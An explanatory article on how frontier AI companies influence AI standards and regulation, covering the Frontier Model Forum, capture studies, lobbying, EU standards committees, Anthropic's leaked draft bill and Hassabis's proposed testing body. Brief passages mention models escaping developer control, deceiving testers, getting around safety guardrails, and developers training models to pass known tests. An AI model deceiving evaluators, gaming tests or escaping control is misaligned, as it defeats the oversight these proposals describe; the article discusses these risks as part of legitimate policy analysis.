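# How a few frontier AI companies shape AI standards, and why it breeds suspicion

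## What AI standards are and what makes them legitimate

AI standards are shared rules and tests for building artificial intelligence systems, checking them and reporting on what they do. Most are not legally binding. They are written by governments, international standards bodies, trade groups and frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies know their own systems better than any outsider does, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the rules, so people question whether they should write them at all.

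That question became a public quarrel in September 2026. On the 13th Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the dominant American labs a cartel in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but complained about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Cohere sells competing systems to banks and defence ministries.

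### The layers of rules

The word "standard" covers rules that vary widely in how binding they are. The least binding are the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. The developer names the dangers it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a capability threshold for each, and promises extra safeguards if a model crosses it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. The company itself judges whether it has kept its promises, and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

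A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes in public, often to a government, and that no authority can enforce. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites such commitments by asking frontier developers to submit their models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A developer that declines breaks no law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the labs' voluntary commitments. Rost expected critics to object that including an arrangement as weak as the voluntary commitments would bias the result, but included them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems in existence.

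Technical standards in the strict sense come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and its sister body for electrical engineering, the IEC, reserve the word for a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, keeps to that narrow meaning but mentions a broader one, which covers any expert body's rules on the quality or performance of a product or practice. The broader meaning suits this subject better, because much of what frontier developers follow has never gone through ISO. The best-known formal AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. Anthropic is among the companies that have begun to use it. The 50 standards experts interviewed for the paper described that uptake as an exception and said that few organisations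 use most international AI standards. One reason, they thought, is that industry groups and government institutes already publish documents that do much the same job.

Codes of practice are more closely tied to the law. The European Commission published one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 to accompany the European Union's AI Act. Signing is optional. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, while a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this some other way.

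Statute is the layer with penalties, and the main example is the AI Act, which lets regulators fine developers. The United States has no comparable federal law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the labs, and that Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

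Voluntary rules can also gain legal weight, which makes them worth fighting over. Companies first wrote safety frameworks by choice, but in September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to write and publish one. Europe uses a gentler mechanism, called a "presumption of conformity". Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and regulators will assume that a company following them complies with the Act unless someone shows otherwise. Many of those standards derive from ISO and IEC texts, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, so a committee's voluntary document can become the usual way to comply with European law.

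Regulators can give official status to a private judge as well as to a private rule. Gomez's example in the essay for Cohere is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules and gave official status to three rating firms, without publishing criteria for how a fourth might qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three, though Gomez leaves out that the Commission had recognised a few others in between, which disappeared through mergers. After 1975, part of the financial system had to buy the opinions that the recognised firms sold.

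Courts can make a voluntary practice hard to avoid when they ask whether a company took reasonable care. Judges usually look at what the rest of the industry does, so a small developer takes a risk if it skips a safety test that every large developer runs. Courts can also require more than the industry does. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, the court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most of the industry carried none. Insurers can also put pressure on companies by refusing to cover them. Fire insurers in Chicago paid for the electrical testing bureau that opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories. No law required its mark at the time, but manufacturers soon found it hard to do without.

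Large customers can have the same effect when they demand certificates from their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI. A grocery chain may buy enough to dictate terms to its suppliers, but the buyers of a general-purpose model are spread across sectors, and few of them buy enough to do the same.

### The frontier developers and their first joint body

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly survey, names three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest labs, which include Elon Musk's company.

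The group is small mainly because computing power is so expensive. Training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and only a company with its own fortune or a very rich backer can pay for that repeatedly before the product earns anything. Testing the models is expensive too. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing organisation in July 2026, he wrote that its funding should come mostly from industry, since it would have to hire top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The expense that keeps rivals out therefore also pushes a testing organisation to rely on money from the companies whose models it would check.

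Skilled people are also scarce, and they move between the same employers. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the industry's risks, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Data is probably the weakest barrier, because anyone can collect much of the text on the internet. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can learn things from them that a newcomer can't. Despite these barriers, competitors can still get close to the leaders. Legis1 reported that a witness at a congressional hearing in June 2026 acknowledged that models anyone can download trail the frontier by only a few months.

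These companies' first joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Google published its copy of their joint announcement as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. Membership seems to have stayed at six since then. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six companies, and the news list in its *Publications*, as it stood on 10 September 2026, includes no later admission. Musk's company and Cohere are not members.

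The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model can therefore qualify without being the best available, which the Forum's *Our mission* explains as a way to include more companies that could contribute. The Forum's *Membership* criteria add stricter conditions. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy such models at scale, must state publicly that they pose risks to public safety and society, and must help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. A company whose leaders think the dangers are overblown could not join without saying the opposite in public. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no grounding in science. In July 2026 Nvidia led more than 30 companies into a separate Open Secure AI Alliance,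 which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, and is funded by its members' fees. Its revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, whereas Anthropic, one of its members, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Four of the Forum's six board members hold policy or public-affairs posts. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, mostly on how to test models for dangerous abilities and what to do about the results. None of these papers is binding. But the Forum credits itself with a key role in pioneering the safety frameworks that its members use, and California's law now requires documents of that type.

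An industry body can be much larger than the Forum. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards so that AI agents from different makers can work together, reached 305 members within a year of its launch. The difference in size is partly due to the kind of standards involved. Roberts and Ziosi explain that companies adopt compatibility standards willingly because everyone sells more when products fit together, whereas rules against harming outsiders cost money and usually require pressure from the law, customers or concern for a company's reputation. The Forum's membership rules also account for part of the difference.

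### Where legitimacy comes from

A rule-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it actually has the right to make rules for other people. Rost uses a test from political philosophy: the rule-maker must be able to justify its decisions with reasons that are open to the people they bind. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) follows the sociologist David Beetham in defining perceived legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful.

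Public trust in a standards body does not always match its legitimacy. A body with good reasons for every rule may meet nothing but suspicion, while one with a friendly public image may enjoy trust it has done little to earn. A poll showing distrust therefore does not prove that a body is illegitimate, and a successful publicity campaign does not make an illegitimate body legitimate.

Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input (who takes part in making the rules) from output (whether the rules produce good results). Vivien Schmidt later added throughput (whether the rule-making process is open, follows its own procedures and is accountable).

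ISO does far better than the Forum on input. Its committees draw on many countries, and the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed praised its broad representation and solid procedures. The Forum has six members, all American companies. Neither body's throughput is easy to check from outside. Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews partly because many standards institutions do not disclose which organisations proposed or helped draft a given standard. The Forum's best case is on output, since its members run the models in question and can publish advice within months, while formal standards bodies struggle to keep up with the technology.

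Roberts and Ziosi propose a division of labour in which the traditional bodies would handle well-established problems and quicker partner institutions would write the detailed specifications at the leading edge. They studied standards against bias in language models, and they warn against extending their argument to every other risk. But if they are right about speed, the rules for the newest and most powerful systems would fall to the quicker institutions, and at present the quickest ones tend to have the narrowest membership.

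Abiri's paper argues against a defence that the Forum's supporters could offer, that a private club may set whatever rules it likes for itself. Frontier developers write the principles that they train their models to follow, and those principles affect what very large numbers of people can ask, read and say. Governments do that kind of thing, so people judge the developers' rules as they would judge a government's, and they notice that no political community ever authorised them. Companies have tried to fill the gap by copying public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that works rather like a court and publishes reasoned decisions on which posts should stay up. Abiri grants that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". The procedures can justify only how a company uses its power, and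 the public was asking why the company has it.

The evidence for this comes mostly from social media and search, where people encounter the rules every day. Most people will never encounter a threshold for virology tests, and they may be content to leave it to engineers, as they do with the thickness of a boiler wall. Abiri argues that audiences "naturally" apply public standards to private rule-makers, but does not measure whether they do so for AI safety testing.

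Still, the argument does apply to some of the Forum's papers. In March 2025 the Forum published a scheme for sorting the results of biological safety tests into those the public should see, those only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. It is sensible to withhold some results, since a detailed one could help someone build a weapon. But the scheme also means that six companies are working out among themselves how much everyone else gets to know about the dangers of their products.

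### Capture, coordination and conspiracy

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they are meant to restrain. In the classic 1971 statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries commonly acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Capture can happen openly, and the people involved may sincerely believe that they are helping. It occurs only when the rule departs from the public interest, so a developer that asks for mandatory testing and gets it has not captured anyone if the public also needed mandatory testing. Capture can also happen without a regulator. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to start their standards body without government oversight, and the body's rules could favour the companies that wrote them.

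A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a powerful group's secret plan. People usually use the term as an insult, but a conspiracy theory can be true. In the 1990s, for example, some of the world's largest makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, secretly met in hotel rooms to fix its price while the FBI filmed them.

Critics and defenders of the AI companies often confuse three things. *Open pursuit of self-interest* is when a company argues in public for rules that suit it. Hassabis did this when he proposed a testing body funded mostly by industry, and Gomez did it when he attacked the idea. Nothing is hidden in such cases, so the only dispute is whether the proposal is good. *Undisclosed coordination* is when competitors deal with one another out of public view. It can be a crime, as with the lysine cartel, or an ordinary confidential meeting, and showing that it happened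 takes documents, witnesses or an admission. An *imagined plot* has no such support. For example, someone might claim that three chief executives dictated every AI law of the past two years at a private dinner, and treat the lack of any trace as a sign of how well they hid it. The main problem with such a claim is that no finding could count against it.

Evidence separates undisclosed coordination from an imagined plot, but it sometimes arrives late. By Berkowitz's account, the heads of the four biggest labs, who rarely agree, all came out for slower development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026. An observer who attributed this to private talks would have had a conspiracy theory that evening, with no proof. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* then reported that three of the four had already been talking before that Saturday.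 Those talks were about a standards body, not a slowdown. The observer would have been right that some of the companies were meeting, but would still have had no evidence that the meetings produced the announcements.

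## How a few developers shape the rules

Frontier developers can influence the rules for AI without any secret plan. They publish safety practices that lawmakers later copy, supply regulators with experts and data, fund research, lobby, spend money on elections, send staff to standards committees and write draft bills. Nearly all of this is legal, and some of it is useful, because regulators who never spoke to the companies would write bad rules. It is hard to say how much difference these activities make, and the two main attempts to study this produced rather different results.

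### What experts and news reports show

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts on AI policy, most of them American. They showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers talk about) in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) in 13, academic capture (influence over researchers) in ten, and information management (choosing what to disclose or withhold) in nine.

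Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas public arguments about capture usually warn that big companies will ask for heavy rules to keep out small ones. Only three interviewees discussed competition, and one of them thought developers weren't yet trying to block rivals because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds now that Anthropic has gone public.

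Interviews are a good way to learn about dinners and private meetings that leave no public record. A former congressional staffer, for example, can describe what companies ask for there. Agenda-setting was treated as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count doesn't measure its effect on any law. The researchers found some of their experts through personal contacts and approached nobody who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing.

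Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms, from bribery and lobbying to "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 articles. They picked 25 articles at random from a pool that researchers had collected because the articles seemed to be about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

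The researchers found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and to get around existing law, such as by ignoring copyright or privacy rules or reading them in a self-serving way. About half the articles also contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness came next.

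The figure of 249 depends heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own pool but in only 3% of those from Reuters. For the "revolving door", people moving between government and industry jobs, the figures were 24% and 5%. A news agency is more likely to report a lawsuit or a speech than a private meeting, which may be why lobbying appears so rarely in the Reuters articles but seemed so important to the people Wei and colleagues interviewed. The categories also leave a lot to judgement. Before the two readers discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

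The two studies also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues use the usual definition, which requires a harmful policy. Birhane and colleagues count attempts at capture and acknowledge that their data cannot link any of them to a regulatory outcome. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That may be right, but a count of attempts can't establish it. Researchers would need to examine individual cases to see whether a company's efforts changed a rule.

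### Setting the agenda

A company often starts to set the agenda by publishing a safety practice before any law exists. Other companies adopt something similar, partly to avoid looking careless. When lawmakers want a rule, they find a ready-made example that the industry already follows and write it into law.

The safety frameworks that California now requires took this route. A few months after Anthropic published the first one, some of the experts in the 2024 interviews worried that such announcements were setting the agenda for regulation, and that has since happened. In Europe, too, developers of the most powerful models who sign the EU's code of practice must send regulators a "Safety and Security Framework" (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

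These rules leave companies much of the freedom they had under their voluntary frameworks. The European code tells developers to choose measures they consider "appropriate" and to justify the choice. California lets them set their own thresholds for danger. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may like such laws because they turn existing practice into a legal duty. A company that already complies pays nothing extra, while its competitors have to catch up.

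None of this proves that the public lost out. Without the companies' frameworks, California might have passed a worse law or none at all. Wei and colleagues themselves note that self-regulation can often be beneficial. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could become a first step towards law or a substitute for it.

Companies that set the agenda can also keep topics off it. One interviewee, who researches AI ethics, complained that the attention paid to generated text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined. The same researcher said that companies treat demographic diversity in generated pictures as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. The former staffer noticed that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared arguing with them to debating strategy with an army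 that produces all the statistics. A civil society group with a good point about fairness may have nothing to contribute to an argument about test scores.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour them. Suppose a legislature is considering independent inspections of AI models. A developer publishes a test for dangerous behaviour, reports that its model passed, and suggests that the industry adopt the test. If legislators accept that as a reason to drop the inspections, the test has protected the developer from oversight, even if it is a good test and its designers were sincere. A safety technique is therefore suspicious only when a company offers it in place of an outside check, since the same test would strengthen oversight if inspectors used it.

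### Experts, data and research money

Regulators need to know what a model can do, and its developer has the best access to it. So they ask the developer, which decides what to tell them beyond what the law requires. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed cited GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI disclosed less about it than about its earlier models, while other developers still routinely released certain data. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, since competitors and criminals also read technical reports. But an official who doesn't know how a company trained its model can't easily dispute what the company says about it.

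Money from companies including Google and Microsoft has also paid for congressional staff working on AI, according to a 2023 Politico report that Wei and colleagues cite. These staff may understand the technology better than anyone else in the office. The former staffer thought their presence also makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which is good or bad depending on whether the extreme proposal was sensible.

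People also move from government into the companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He then helped found Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another interviewee pointed to an aide of Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, who took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. That example is weaker because the guests included Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, whom Schumer might well have invited anyway.

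If companies control regulators through information, we would expect them to submit a lot of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked this for one official channel, the written comments that anyone may send on US federal agencies' proposed rules and requests for information. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 of these notices about AI, used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared the results by type of commenter.

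In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

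The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of author. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, of which 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

These findings count against the idea that companies flood the public record with technical evidence, but they don't rule out company influence on regulators. The business category covers firms of every kind, not just frontier developers, and a company that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues don't know whether any of the citations changed a regulator's mind. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying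 change to the binding text.

Research money has a slower and less direct effect. Universities can't afford the computing power needed to study the largest models, so academics turn to the companies for it, along with grants, joint appointments and jobs for their students. One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favours research useful to whoever owns the computers. Companies can also find academics who already agree with them and pay for a professorship or an advisory post. Those academics then have more time and prominence when a legislator is looking for an independent expert.

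Ties to the industry are common even among its critics. One interviewee recalled asking a circle of them at FAccT, a leading conference on the social effects of AI, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and said a large percentage had. Large technology companies also sponsor FAccT and a similar conference called AIES, according to Birhane and colleagues. Yet Birhane and colleagues presented their attack on the industry at FAccT, and Wei and colleagues presented theirs at AIES, so the sponsors evidently don't decide what gets published. The industry's critics also have patrons, such as Luminate, a foundation that helps fund Birhane's laboratory and supports campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies. This channel of influence has the most documented ties, but its effect is the least documented, since neither paper traces a corporate grant to a research finding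 and then to a rule.

### Lobbying and elections

Lobbying is easier to count, partly because American and European law requires some disclosure. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023, according to the campaign group Public Citizen, which Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

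A high share of meetings is weak evidence of capture by itself. Officials writing rules for an industry have to talk to it, and a register doesn't record who persuaded whom. But the imbalance means officials hear one side's arguments far more often. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub.

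Much of the pressure comes through trade associations. A large company can have more say in an association's position than smaller members do, and officials may then mistake that position for the view of the whole industry. The same expert considered apparent industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", since governments tend to defer to it. An association can also oppose a rule that one of its members publicly supports. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues add that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less keen on it in private.

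Election money is more visible. Elon Musk, whose company is a frontier developer, gave about $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Apple's chief executive personally gave the same amount. Birhane and colleagues list these gifts alongside Musk's, but describe them as contributions from the four companies to Trump's campaign. American companies may not give directly to a candidate for federal office, but they can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns independently of the candidates.

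In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light regulation and a single national rule instead of differing state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

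The developers also disagree about particular bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with its two main rivals over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate. The bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models.

These splits weaken the claim that "the AI companies" buy the laws they want, because a company can't easily buy a law while its competitor pays for the opposing campaign. But rich companies on both sides can still decide what the campaign is about. A candidate who cares mainly about AI in policing or artists' copyright may get no money from either side.

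### Staffing the standards committees

The influence of large companies is best documented in JTC 21, a European committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. It is writing their standards for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, such as systems used in hiring or education. The presumption of conformity will apply once the European Commission approves the standards.

A company gains influence in JTC 21 by having staff in many countries. It can join the national standards body in every European country where it has an office, and each body sends a delegation to JTC 21. Only the delegations vote, but working groups draft the standards, and the experts in those groups speak for themselves and their employers. A multinational can therefore put people into several delegations as well as the working groups, while a small firm might manage to send one person to a single delegation or working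 group. Trade unions and consumer groups have a right to take part and receive some public money to do so, but they can't vote.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, therefore used LinkedIn and other public pages to identify 143 people who said they were members or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. The report doesn't name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies it found, so influence on this committee seems to lie with older and larger technology companies, only some of which build frontier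 models.

The count missed many experts, since the Commission put the total at more than 200, and people who advertise their membership online may differ from those who don't. Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer active in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them. Another expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to express very similar opinions, and then discovering that "they all have the same line manager".

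The European Commission has given conflicting accounts of who takes part. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority of participants, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It also stressed in its written answers (European Commission, 2025) that several of its officials were following the work much more closely than usual. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group launched in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't open.

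The two counts may differ because they sort people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry, while a self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on a questionnaire. Outsiders don't know the categories or how many people answered, so they can't tell which count is closer to the truth. The Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics on this. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing separate academic work, also describe the members as mostly from industry. They say few others take part, either because they lack the money or because they don't know that they can.

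CEN and CENELEC responded in an annex to the Commission's reply, but did not supply a breakdown of members. They pointed out that every draft standard goes through a public enquiry before the final vote, and that they had done more than usual to inform outsiders about AI standards, with a website and a newsletter that has around 500 subscribers. Their rules keep working documents internal. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision that ended the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

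ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work, had an editor from Microsoft who then became JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text. Others objected that this text deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to someone's rights against its own profits. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for this part of the Act.

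The companies had an advantage in numbers and a finished text, but they still didn't get what they wanted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Gardhouse and colleagues say late standards were a key reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Some people involved suspect the companies dragged things out on purpose, and one expert in the 2024 interviews had a similar suspicion about AI standards bodies. Nobody has produced evidence of intent, though a company that dislikes the rules gains from the delay whether or not it caused it.

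Karen Yeung, a law professor, thinks the arrangement itself is the mistake. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, she and a co-author, Shaw, argue that the Commission should take charge of standards on politically disputed digital products by issuing what EU law calls common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so for now but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

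### Writing the bill

The most direct way for a company to influence a law is to draft it. Congressional offices have small staffs, and a legislator who likes a company's proposal may ask for a draft in legal language. If the company sends one, the office doesn't have to start from scratch, and everyone else then argues over the company's definitions and thresholds.

In 2026, Anthropic pitched Congress a confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping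 its developer's control. The wording mirrors California's AI laws, including the one that made safety frameworks compulsory.

Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine the developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the government would have to prove the imminent danger to a court before it could block a model, and that the federal law would override some state laws.

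Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill infuriated safety advocates and put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Hashim thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and feared that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later.

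The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty. A model that helps someone design a pathogen might cause no deaths until months after its release, and only if that person goes through with it, so a government lawyer would struggle to convince a judge beforehand that the danger was imminent. There is a reasonable case for a high bar, since a government that could block any model at will might use the power against companies it disliked. But if the government could act only once a disaster was under way, it would have very little power to prevent one.

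The rule on payment is also weaker than it looks, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants the developer to hire it again. Credit-rating firms had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage bonds chose and paid the firms that rated those bonds. Stanciuc reports that the draft would also let evaluators operate without a licence. Registration would therefore do little to keep out a firm that gained customers by being lenient.

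Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. A spokesperson said it contained the proposals of the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had been promoting to lawmakers since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see the ideas written as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Cimino also said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. The framework's ideas were therefore public well before the leak, but people objected to the draft's thresholds and exceptions, which had not been public.

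The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not accept this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He argued that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for, and that legislators will treat the text as an opening bid, so a weak text will probably lead to an even weaker compromise.

Anthropic admitted that the passage on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. But Mowshowitz thought the company's response addressed specific, minor complaints and missed the bill's central problem.

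## The joint standards body planned in 2026

Anthropic's draft bill needed Congress to pass it, but during the same months Anthropic was also working with Google and OpenAI on a standards body that the three companies could set up themselves. At first, in July 2026, they wanted a testing organisation overseen by the federal government. They turned to self-regulation after the White House failed to create one.

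### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July he proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA polices American brokerage firms, which pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Hassabis wanted the new body's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

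The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer let people download it. Models below it would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier-class models up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Trump's June executive order. The body would test them for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around their safety guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

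Developers would help write the early tests. Hassabis wanted the body to write its own tests once it had enough expertise, and to keep them from the developers, who could otherwise train a model to do well on them. The body would also replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. The proposal also says, in a single sentence, that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough.

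Hassabis wanted the body to update the threshold as AI improves, so a model that counted as frontier-class in 2026 might be exempt in 2027, even though it could help someone make a weapon just as well as before. This matters because downloadable models trail the leading ones by only a few months. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would still cover the 2026 model, but it would also cover more small companies as those abilities spread.

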